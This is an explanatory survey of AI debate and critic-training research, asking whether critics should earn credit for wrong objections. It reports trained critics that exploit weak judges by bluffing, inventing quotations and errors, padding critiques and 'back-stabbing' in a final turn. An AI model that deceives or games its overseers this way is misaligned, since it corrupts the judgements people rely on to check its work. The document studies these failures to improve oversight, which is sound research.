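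Suppose the last round of a debate about 24 concerns the step that the product is divisible by 8, and the estimator has given this step a probability of 0.5. The proposer says that 0.5 is too low and gives the missing reason, which the human accepts. The proposer gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the estimator loses 0.5 for underestimating a true step. The estimator's doubt has drawn the clarification without a false objection. The estimator doesn't need credit for this, because the proposer now has its own incentive to clear up the doubt.

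Suppose the step is instead the false one in the proof about 48, which claims that the product is divisible by 16. Then the same estimate of 0.5 is too high, and the proposer gains 0.5 by saying so, even though this undermines its own argument.

An estimator can also cope with a flaw it cannot find. Suppose one of the ten sub-claims an argument needs is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. Whichever one the proposer picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the proposer gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate either.

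The same tactic also works against a correct argument. Even if all ten sub-claims are true, the estimator can give each a probability of 0.9, which makes the probability that all ten hold about 0.35 if they are independent. The proposer has no single large error to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore guarantees success to an honest proposer only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the conclusion. A long proof in which every step is essential doesn't meet this condition. An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence may meet it, but the protocol can't check that the pieces are independent.

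The guarantee against a dishonest proposer doesn't require stability, but the estimator must use more computation than the proposer. The factor grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per step, so each step must have only a few. When the stability and solvability conditions hold, the proposer answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the proposer commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses its best response, so training has to produce an estimator that keeps responding optimally as the proposer changes.

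### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a pair and found little sign of learning. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for both roles and gave it multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models from OpenAI and Google replaced the human judge. They trained the estimator on the squared error of its probabilities and the proposer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

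The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though it was given the passage.

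Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than a result of small scale, though they don't think the failures refute the theory. Their experiment can't establish that the failures are structural. The main run had at most 100 training rounds and updated the proposer only every fifth round, or about 20 times, and a penalty kept the proposer close to the original model. The debates were also shallow, and none of the tests deliberately hid a flaw. The experiment did reveal a practical obstacle. If the sub-claims are incoherent, the final judgements become noisy, and neither debater gets a useful signal to learn from.

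### Random checks

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues do without the probabilities. The proposer breaks its claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. The critic can either win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, or pick one sub-claim to examine further. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the last sub-claim. The proposer wins if it was right about that one and otherwise loses.

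To measure sensitivity, the critic gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$. Any set $B$ of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this:

$$\rho=\min_t\sum_i t_i\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such } B.$$

In the earlier example, the proposer says that two thirds of $N$ papers support a claim that needs a majority. Overturning the conclusion takes at least $N/6$ of those papers, so a weight of $6/N$ on each is enough. The total is

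$$\rho=\frac{2N}{3}\times\frac{6}{N}=4.$$

The critic picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the critic finds a false sub-claim with probability at least $1/\rho$, here one quarter. For the fragile claim that rests on 50 of 99 papers, $\rho$ is 50. The rules limit $\rho$, and a proposer who exceeds the limit loses.

The critic only has to understand how the argument fits together. It doesn't have to know which papers are bad, or pretend to know. But even when the proposer is lying about the overall claim, an honest critic who follows the rules can miss the lie up to three times in four. In those debates the paper it picked supports the claim, so the proposer wins and the critic gets nothing. If the reward depends only on that verdict, the critic earns the same for a sound check as for an unfounded objection.

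Trainers therefore have to assess the checks over many runs. The probability that ten independent checks all miss the same false claim is only $(3/4)^{10}\approx0.06$. Deeper debates need many more checks. If each paper's reliability rests on a two-thirds majority of further evidence, the guaranteed chance of catching the lie falls to one in sixteen per run, and it takes 47 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Li and colleagues prove that this growth is close to unavoidable. For an argument with $d$ levels, any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions.

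Trainers could treat a claim as false if its proposer loses any of ten runs. This rule would usually catch the false claim, but if the judge makes a mistake in 2% of checks, a proposer with a true claim would also lose at least one run about 18% of the time. Comparing the share of lost runs takes more runs but is safer, because that share is about 26% for the false claim and 2% for the true one.

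Credit should go to the method of picking papers rather than to a pick that happens to find a false one. If the seventh paper happens to be false in many training debates, a critic rewarded for each discovery will learn to check the seventh paper, and the proposer can then learn to put its lies elsewhere. Since the weights already determine how often to pick each sub-claim, a program could draw the sub-claims, and nobody would need to reward the critic for individual checks.

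Random checks don't work for every argument. In a proof where every step is essential, the sensitivity $\rho$ equals the number of steps. A proof with four essential steps has the same sensitivity as the claim about the papers, but one with a hundred has a sensitivity of 100. Under a strict limit on $\rho$, the author of the longer proof would lose even if every step was correct.

### Sincere mistakes

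These protocols can replace deliberately wrong objections. A critic who would otherwise call a step false only to get an explanation can question a copy of the proposer or give the step a low probability. The protocols can also replace guesses by a critic who knows that an argument fails but can't say where.

These rule changes do less about sincere mistakes. A critic that mistakenly believes the product of $p-1$ and $p+1$ need not be divisible by 8 has no reason to ask about it first, because it thinks it knows the answer. In the OpenAI format, the critic would object, the proposer would challenge the objection, and the critic would lose the debate for a mistake that helped the judge. In prover-estimator debate, the mistake would appear as a low probability, say 0.1. This would still draw the clarification, because the proposer would gain 0.9 by correcting it, but the estimator would lose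 0.9. With random checks, the critic's belief would have no effect, so the proposer would give the missing reason only if a check landed on that step.

A mistaken objection can also contain information that a question lacks. The counterexample 2 × 6 = 12 shows the proposer that the critic has overlooked the condition that the two even numbers are consecutive. If the critic only asked why the product is divisible by 8, the proposer might repeat that both factors are even.

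Another option is to let a mistaken critic concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which both debaters try to find the correct answer. At each turn, they identify the crux of their disagreement, revise their confidence and may adopt the other's answer. A critic could make the mistaken objection, read the reply and then agree that the proof is correct. But the protocol assumes that both debaters already try to find the right answer, so training still needs a reward that makes them do so.

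## Whether wrong objections improve answers and verdicts

Most debate training still lets the critic raise any objection, so wrong objections keep occurring, through bluffing or sincere mistakes. Whether they deserve credit depends partly on whether they help. Researchers disagree about this, often because they measure different things. For example, a training run can improve the proposer's answers while making the judge less accurate and the critic less honest.

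### The proposer's answers

The best evidence that an adversarial critic improves answers comes from Kenton and colleagues. They compared their debates with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the proposer wrote solutions for the judge and had no critic. In the other, a program checked each final answer against the answer key, which gives a rough ceiling on what a judge could achieve. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

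$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

The two-point gain is small and rests on four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one with the answer key. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge overstates the certainty of the results. They put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. It fell as training continued without a critic but held steady with debate. This matters on questions without an answer key, where trainers can't tell when to stop.

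They had to restrain the critic to get this result. In early trials its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized any excess. They think debate training will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error.

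The concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues describe had less reassuring results. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the judge was a much smaller Llama model. The questions were harder problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. But in the longer of two debate formats, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

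A proposer can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training compares the proposer's attempts with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 5%. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 84% to 43%. But a correct solution is still 25 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions.

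Kenton and colleagues saw the same separation between answers and verdicts when they instructed the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and training didn't correct this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary instructions. This supports Brown-Cohen and Kenton's view that a lying critic is acceptable as long as the proposer's first answers are correct.

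The researchers who ran the MATH experiment were less comfortable with dishonest critics. They granted that someone who cares only about answers might accept them, but thought the exploitation of the judge might be their most important finding. Their caution seems right, because the 25-point advantage in the example lasts only while the attacks work better on wrong solutions than on right ones. If the critic learns to defeat every solution equally often, the proposer can no longer learn from the attacks.

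The rise in accuracy in the MATH experiment is also weak evidence. It comes from one random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. When they replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, all the training methods did about equally well. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to fit its reasoning within that limit.

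### What critics learn to say

The critic in the MATH experiment learned to make spurious critiques, condemning solutions as incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language regardless of their merits. In the longer format, each debater spoke twice and the critic spoke last. There the critic learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct and then declare it wrong in its final turn, a tactic the researchers call a "back-stab".

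The rewards in the proof example explain the timing. Under a verdict reward, the wrong objection about the factor of 8 earns the critic 0.10 if the proposer gets a chance to answer and 0.60 if it doesn't. A critic that can choose when to object should therefore wait for the last turn. In doing so, it learns to prevent the reply that could have made its wrong objection useful.

The researchers suggest two remedies. The first is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would discourage the back-stab only if the proposer had a chance to respond to it. The penalty might also apply to the objection about the factor of 8, which the proposer can refute in a sentence, even though the exchange raises the judge's final belief in the truth by 0.24. The second remedy is to have both debaters make their final statements at the same time. The critic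 could then not tailor its last message to the proposer's, but it could still save a new attack for the end unless the judge disregarded objections that first appear there. The researchers doubt whether such patches would produce a robust protocol.

With word limits and a competent judge, critics behaved better. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but they also quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

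In one of their transcripts, a wrong objection fails to persuade the judge. The problem asks when three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, and the proposer gives a complete and correct solution. The critic claims that the proposer contradicted itself about sequences that start with zero. The proposer has no chance to reply, but the judge works through the algebra, finds no contradiction and accepts the solution.

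Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. It seems to have struggled mainly with persuading the judge. It could probably recognise errors, because it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself. This is discouraging for credit rules based on the judge's belief in the truth, which depend on the same noisy judge. But the experiment concerned critiques of fixed solutions, so it doesn't show whether a critic could learn to provoke useful replies.

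### The judge's verdicts, with and without a reply

Replies helped most when the judge was weak and the critic had learned to bluff. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters.

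With the weakened judge, letting the proposer reply kept both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers more accurate during training. Debates with a reply did best, followed by debates without one, then training with no critic. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no reply. Adding a reply made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

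Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a wrong objection can be useful once the proposer answers it, but it compares answered bluffs with unanswered ones. In the proof example, the gap between the two is 0.9 versus 0.4, and it would be large even if the objection had contributed nothing. The objection's own contribution is the difference between 0.9 and the 0.66 the judge reaches when the critic is silent.

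The replies didn't always clarify much either. The proposer also learned to use capitals and to accuse the critic. In one transcript with the weakened judge, the critic asks the judge to look closely at a derivative without saying what is wrong with it. The proposer replies that the derivative is standard and correct, and repeats the argument from its solution. The judge reaches the right verdict, but the reply gave it almost no new information.

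Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters, found no benefit from replies. They gave judges proposed answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and measured how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer with no critic.

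Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, one of the three gains shrank to 7 points. For the three pairs that benefited, Elasky and colleagues then removed everything after the critic's first message. The scores were statistically indistinguishable from those for the full debates, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

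Much of the difference from the weakened-judge experiment probably comes from the critics. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer and didn't train it to win. When the critic was mistaken, it had usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than invented a flaw in a right one, so there were few wrong objections for a reply to correct. The judges that benefited also tended to check the critic's claims themselves, doing so in at least 91% of the transcripts behind their correct verdicts. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. In one pair, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

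A judge that stops checking will accept the critic's mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the work to mathematics and compared debates in which the critic was right with those in which it was wrong. For the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, which is the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder questions, which would lower the judge's recall anyway, so the critic's mistakes can't explain the whole drop. Many of those mistakes may also have been endorsements of wrong answers, which are weak evidence about the effect of wrong objections.

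One commenter objected that this format was a grader with extra steps, since nobody had to argue against the proposer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. For future training, they propose rewarding the winner and penalizing the loser when the debaters disagree. When the debaters agree, both are penalized if they are wrong, and neither gets anything if they are right. Under this rule, the critic in the proof example would be penalized for objecting and get nothing for agreeing, so it would learn to agree, and the judge might never hear the clarification.

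### More rounds and stronger critics

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to study the effects of training with fewer resources. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged every resulting debate. The researchers simulated a trained proposer by choosing the highest-scoring of 20 solutions, and a trained critic by choosing the most damaging of 10 critiques. Each question required more than 50,000 messages, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

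On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. The reply also helped on visual puzzles. On proofs in the formal language Lean, the critic helped but the reply lowered accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference in any of the three areas.

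In a follow-up, one of the researchers found a likely explanation for why a critic helps but a stronger critic doesn't, by comparing two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques greatly improved the choice of solutions. Picking the most damaging critique improved it very little, except on programming problems with a reply to the critique. Several critiques together give a steadier estimate of how good a solution is, whereas the most damaging one may be only the most convincing bluff.

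Arcadia Alignment doesn't regard the question as settled, because harder selection from a fixed pool leaves fewer examples and noisier estimates. The early trials by Kenton and colleagues also provide contrary evidence, since debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. Training can push a proposer much further than picking the best of 20 solutions. A proposer that faces the same critic on thousands of problems can learn tricks that work on it every time, so a fixed critic may be good enough only until the proposer learns them.

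The results on replies are also compatible with those of Elasky and colleagues. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so it had to attack every correct solution, which left many more false claims for the replies to correct. The two teams also measured different outcomes, and a reply that rarely changes whether a judge accepts a given answer can still change which of 20 answers scores highest.

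One of the published examples contains a useful wrong objection that nobody seems to have noticed. The problem is to find how many steps a random walk from the centre of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$ takes on average to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, which is wrong. Two critics tested it on a tree with two arms of length 1, where it gives 6. One calculated that 6 was correct, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. The other miscalculated the answer as 4 and declared the formula refuted, and the score fell to 0.

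Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the end of an arm, then four more on average to reach the other end. The winning critic therefore reached the right conclusion with the wrong number, much like the critic in the debate about 48. A meta-verifier like the one DeepSeek trained might have given the critic no reward. The objection was useful without a reply, but a proposer that checked the calculation would have found 5, which also refutes the proposer's formula.

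Wrong objections can do harm that the proof example doesn't show. To save money, the researchers had turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so the critic reasoned in front of the judge. It often claimed several flaws, concluded that they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had become suspicious and might not accept it. A wrong objection can therefore make a right one later in the debate less useful, and any rule that credits wrong objections should also count this loss.

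### Wrong dissenters in human groups

The idea that a mistaken objection can help is older than AI debate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied disagreement in juries, companies and airline crews for decades. She argues in the World Economic Forum's *This is why being a troublemaker might benefit society* (2018) that a challenge to the majority makes people think harder even when the challenger is wrong.

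Psychologists have tested this with "hidden profile" tasks. A group chooses among several options, and each member knows some facts that the others don't. Anyone who relies only on their own facts will prefer an inferior option, and the group can identify the best one only by pooling what its members know. In the original experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were split among members.

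Disagreement didn't help groups choose better, though Stasser and Titus had expected it to. The best option was found by 24% of groups when the scattered facts led all four members to favour the same wrong one, but by only 12% when the facts split the members between two wrong options.

Later results were more favourable. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, asked groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups that began in agreement chose the best candidate. With one dissenter, 5% did, and when each member initially favoured a different candidate, 50% did. But in that last case one member must have favoured the best candidate already, so the 50% may show only that it helps to have a member who is right.

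Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, removed this problem by adding a fourth candidate. Three of the four were inferior and equally attractive, so the three members of a group could all disagree and all be wrong. Of the 135 groups, those that began in agreement on an inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even when every member was wrong, and did better still when one member was right. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. Disagreement helped mainly by making discussion more intense, and partly by making the choice of facts to discuss less biased.

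This is the best evidence that wrong opinions can bring out useful information, and the mechanism resembles the one in the proof example, where the proposer knows the missing reason but doesn't mention it. The resemblance is limited, though, because a dissenter in these groups also has facts that the others lack, so some of the benefit may come from those facts rather than from the others' replies. The members also want the same outcome, and nobody gains by misleading the group.

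Dissent appears to help more when it is sincere. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared people who really disagreed with people assigned to argue the opposing side. Sincere dissenters did more to stimulate good solutions, whether or not the others knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues do cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions. But a critic trained on verdicts is closer to a devil's advocate than to a sincere dissenter, because it attacks regardless of what it believes. The studies of human groups therefore support tolerating a critic's honest mistakes more than they support tolerating its bluffs.

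### An experiment on the reply itself

None of these studies isolates the effect that a wrong objection has through the reply it draws. Adding or removing a reply shows only the reply's value once someone has objected, and adding or removing a critic combines the effects of right and wrong objections. To isolate it, experimenters would have to see what the proposer adds when given a second turn without an objection.

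Researchers could start with solutions to problems that have an answer key, collect critiques from a trained critic, and have experts pick out those that allege an error where none exists. They would then run the debate from each solution in four ways, as in C3. The last column gives the judge's average belief in the truth for the proof example.

| Version of the debate | What the judge reads after the solution | Belief in the truth |
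|---|---|---|
| Objection | The wrong objection and the proposer's reply to it | 0.90 |
| Silence | Whatever the proposer adds unprompted | 0.66 |
| Transplant | The wrong objection, then what the proposer wrote after silence | 0.50 |
| Question | An honest question about the same step and the proposer's reply | 0.90 |

Comparing the first three versions shows the objection's total effect and how much of that effect comes through the reply. The fourth version shows whether the critic could have achieved the same result without saying anything false. If it could, there is little reason to reward the wrong objection.

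The training program that Kenton and colleagues built can already resample critiques of a fixed solution, so the experimenters would mainly need to add the other versions and the experts' labels. They should report right and wrong solutions separately, because a reply that defends a sound proof and one that defends a false answer can move the judge by the same amount. If wrong objections raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 75%, the experimenters would need about 1,250 separate debates per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Using the same solutions in every version should reduce this number.

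A further stage would test the proposer's answers, which are what trainers keep. Two proposers would train against the same critic, but in one run a filter would replace every wrong objection with a question about the same step. If the two proposers then wrote equally good first answers to new problems, the wrong objections would have helped no more than the questions did.

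## What critics learn when paid for the revisions they draw

Several teams have already trained critics by rewarding them for the responses they draw. The proposer writes an answer, the critic comments on it, and the proposer revises it. The critic's reward depends on how good the revision is so, unlike in debate, neither gains at the other's expense. Researchers hope this will produce helpful critics, but it might produce careless ones, because a false comment that happens to prompt a good revision can receive as much reward as a true one.

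In these experiments, the proposer usually tries to follow the critique, whereas a debater defends its answer. The scorer usually compares answers without reading the critique, so the critic can't win rewards just by sounding convincing.

### Critique utility

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define the utility of a critique as the probability that a judge prefers a revision written after it to the original answer. For a question $x$, an original answer $y_0$ and a critique $c$,

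$$\mathrm{CU}(c\mid y_0,x)=P\big(y\succ y_0\mid y\sim\pi_c\big),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the distribution of revisions the proposer might write after reading $c$, and $\succ$ means that the judge prefers the answer on the left.

To estimate this, the proposer writes five revisions. A judge model compares each revision with the original twice, swapping the order in case it favours whichever answer comes first. A comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The estimate is the average of the ten scores.

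A wrong critique can score well. Suppose the proposer must revise the proof about 24 after a critic objects that the product need not be divisible by 8. Nine times out of ten, the proposer adds the missing reason and the judge prefers the new proof. The tenth time, the proposer believes the critic and withdraws a true claim, and the judge prefers the old proof. The objection's utility is therefore 0.9. A critic that correctly approves the proof and suggests no changes gets only 0.5, because comparing the unchanged proof with itself always gives a tie. An honest request for the missing reason might get 1.0, since it gives the proposer no cause to withdraw anything.

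Yu and colleagues' training method, RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization), is designed to produce a critic that writes each critique $c$ with probability proportional to $p(c)\,e^{\mathrm{CU}/\beta}$. Here $p(c)$ is how often the critic wrote that critique before training, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the critic closer to those original frequencies. With $\beta=0.2$, training would multiply the frequency of the wrong objection relative to the correct approval by about 7.4, and the frequency of the honest request relative to the wrong objection by about 1.6.

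The critic can also earn a high utility by solving the problem instead of criticising the answer. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that one model often went on to solve the problem in its critique, despite instructions to stop at the first mistake. The revisions then partly measured how well the critic could solve problems.

Yu and colleagues compared RCO with training a critic on a judge's preferences between critiques. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the critic, average utility was 75.8% before training, 72.9% after training on preferences and 84.3% after RCO. On grade-school mathematics, 42% of the original answers were right. After revision, accuracy was 58% with the untrained critic, 61% with the one trained on preferences and 71% with RCO.

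Human evaluators then compared this RCO critic with others. RCO's critiques won 8.5 percentage points more often than they lost against the critic trained on preferences, and 50.5 points more often against an untrained model with 70 billion parameters. But RCO's margins over the two were nearly equal, at 20.5 and 19.5 points, when the evaluators compared the resulting revisions. How good a critique looks is therefore a poor guide to how good a revision it will draw.

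These critics don't seem to have become careless. The evaluators often preferred RCO's critiques for being correct or easy to act on, while the critic trained on preferences sometimes made mistaken ones. But Yu and colleagues did not count how many high-utility critiques were false.

### Critics that can't tell right from wrong

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found further problems. They kept the proposer fixed and trained critics on grade-school mathematics with three different rewards. $R(y)$ is 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $R(y')$ is the same score for the revised answer.

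- The refinement reward is $R(y')$.
- The difference reward is $R(y')-R(y)$.
- The correction reward is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The refinement and difference rewards made critics too conservative. These critics encouraged the proposer to leave its answers alone, which protected right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. The correction reward made critics too aggressive, which led the proposer to fix more errors but also to change more right answers to wrong ones. In every case, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

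The refinement and difference rewards unsurprisingly had similar effects. The critic can't change the original answer, so subtracting $R(y)$ doesn't change which critique earns the highest reward.

A small calculation shows why the correction reward encourages more criticism. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is right with probability $t$. If it approves, the proposer changes nothing. If it criticises, the proposer fixes a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability 0.2. Under the refinement reward, criticism pays when

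$$0.3(1-t)>0.2t,$$

which means $t<0.6$. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer costs the critic only 0.2 instead of 1, so criticism pays when $0.3(1-t)>0.04t$, or $t<0.88$. A critic that is 85% sure the answer is right should still attack it.

A threshold of 0.6 maximises the accuracy of the final answers. If critics trained on the refinement reward are still too cautious, the problem must lie in how they learn. Perhaps leaving answers alone is easier to learn than finding errors.

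Xi and colleagues conclude that rewarding critics only for revisions makes them more helpful but leaves them poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their results support this, although the gain in helpfulness was often small. They tested two existing methods that reward only revisions, using models of two sizes and three sets of mathematics problems. One method came from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewarded critics when revised code passed its tests. Compared with a critic trained only to imitate examples, the two methods raised accuracy after revision by 0.3 to 7.1 percentage points, and changed the critics' accuracy in judging the original answers by between −3.5 and +4.0 points.

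Xi and colleagues' own method has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it earns the refinement reward plus 0.2 for a correct judgement, with a penalty for drifting from what it learned in the first stage. The method raised judging accuracy by 8 to 18 points over the imitating critic, and accuracy after revision by 4 to 10 points.

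Rewarding a critic only for the revisions it draws can even worsen its existing judgement. On a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the smaller critic judged 68.2% of answers correctly after the first stage. The full second stage raised this to 69.9%, but the same stage without the reward for judging and the penalty for drifting lowered it to 61.6%.

RCO's results seem to contradict this, but they come from a more forgiving test. Yu and colleagues also rewarded their critics only for the revisions they drew, and all five critics improved by 4 to 8 points at picking the better of two answers. A critic that finds fault with everything can still pick the better answer if it finds more fault with the worse one, but it will wrongly reject many right answers when it judges them one at a time.

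### Paying for correct judgements too

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, also reward the critic for correct judgements, and make the payment for revisions depend on them. The critic receives 1 for correctly saying whether the answer is right. If the answer is wrong and the critic says so, the proposer writes $m$ revisions (eight in their experiments), and the critic also receives

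$$\lambda\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1[y_i=a],$$

where $a$ is the true answer and $\lambda$ sets the weight on revisions.

Under this rule, a critic that wrongly objects to the proof about 24 earns nothing, however good the revision is, because it rejected a true claim. It would have earned 1 by approving the proof. In the debate about 48, the critic that attacks a true step still earns the full 1, plus a share for any successful revisions, because nothing like DeepSeek's meta-verification checks its reasons. This is a practical concern, since Tang and colleagues found that critics trained on examples often reached the right judgement through flawed reasoning.

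Most of the improvement came from rewarding the critic for its judgements. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in both roles, accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition was 14.4% before revision and 15.0% after revision with a critic trained on examples. It reached 19.6% when the critic was rewarded only for its judgements throughout training, and 21.2% when the last part of training also rewarded it for revisions. The pattern was similar on two other sets of problems. With a stronger reasoning model, adding the reward for revisions improved accuracy on one set of problems, but made almost no difference or slightly reduced accuracy on the other two.

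Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCrit*, trained a critic for a different task, deciding whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic. The critic scores the proposer's draft 0, 1 or 2 and earns reward for scoring right drafts high and wrong ones low. It also receives +1 if its feedback leads the proposer to fix a wrong answer, −1 if the feedback spoils a right one, and 0 if the answer stays as it was. The zero is meant to keep the critic from learning to give generic or unnecessary advice.

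The neutral rating probably doesn't do this. With only two possible answers, the reward equals $R(y')-R(y)$, which is Xi and colleagues' difference reward. Training compares several critiques of the same draft, for which $R(y)$ is fixed, so the critic has the same incentives as if it got 1 for a right revision and 0 for a wrong one. Generic praise of a right answer does as well as any other comment that leaves it right. The neutral rating would make a difference on questions with more possible answers, where the critic would lose a point if the revision replaced one wrong answer with another.

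In the proof about 24, the claim is true before and after the exchange, so the wrong objection would score 0 for its effect on the answer, the same as silence, even though it leads to a complete proof. Rewarding critics for changes in the final answer leaves improvements in the explanation unrewarded.

Removing the reward for fixes lowered the F1 score after revision from 83.1 to 82.6 on one dataset and from 80.7 to 79.4 on another. Removing the reward for accurate scoring instead lowered the scores to 82.2 and 79.6. The two parts of the reward seem to matter about equally, though the differences are small.

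### Scoring the critique together with the revision

In August 2026, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared the main options directly on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. They trained separate critics from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a different reward from a larger judge model:

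- For outcome gain, the judge sees the original and the revision but not the critique. It gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse.
- For critique quality, the judge sees the original and the critique but not the revision. It grades the critique on qualities such as specificity and faithfulness to the text.
- For TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), the judge sees everything. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the proposer followed it and whether that weakness improved, then gives one score from 1 to 10.

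One column of the table gives the gain in WritingBench score from a single revision, where the originals averaged 72.33. The other columns give the proposer's scores after it trained on the revisions each critic prompted.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | WritingBench | Long creative texts | Key points covered in research reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained proposer) | – | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93 |
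| Larger model, no critic training | +1.49 | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46 |
| Trained on outcome gain | +2.11 | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37 |
| Trained on critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19 |
| Trained on TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21 |

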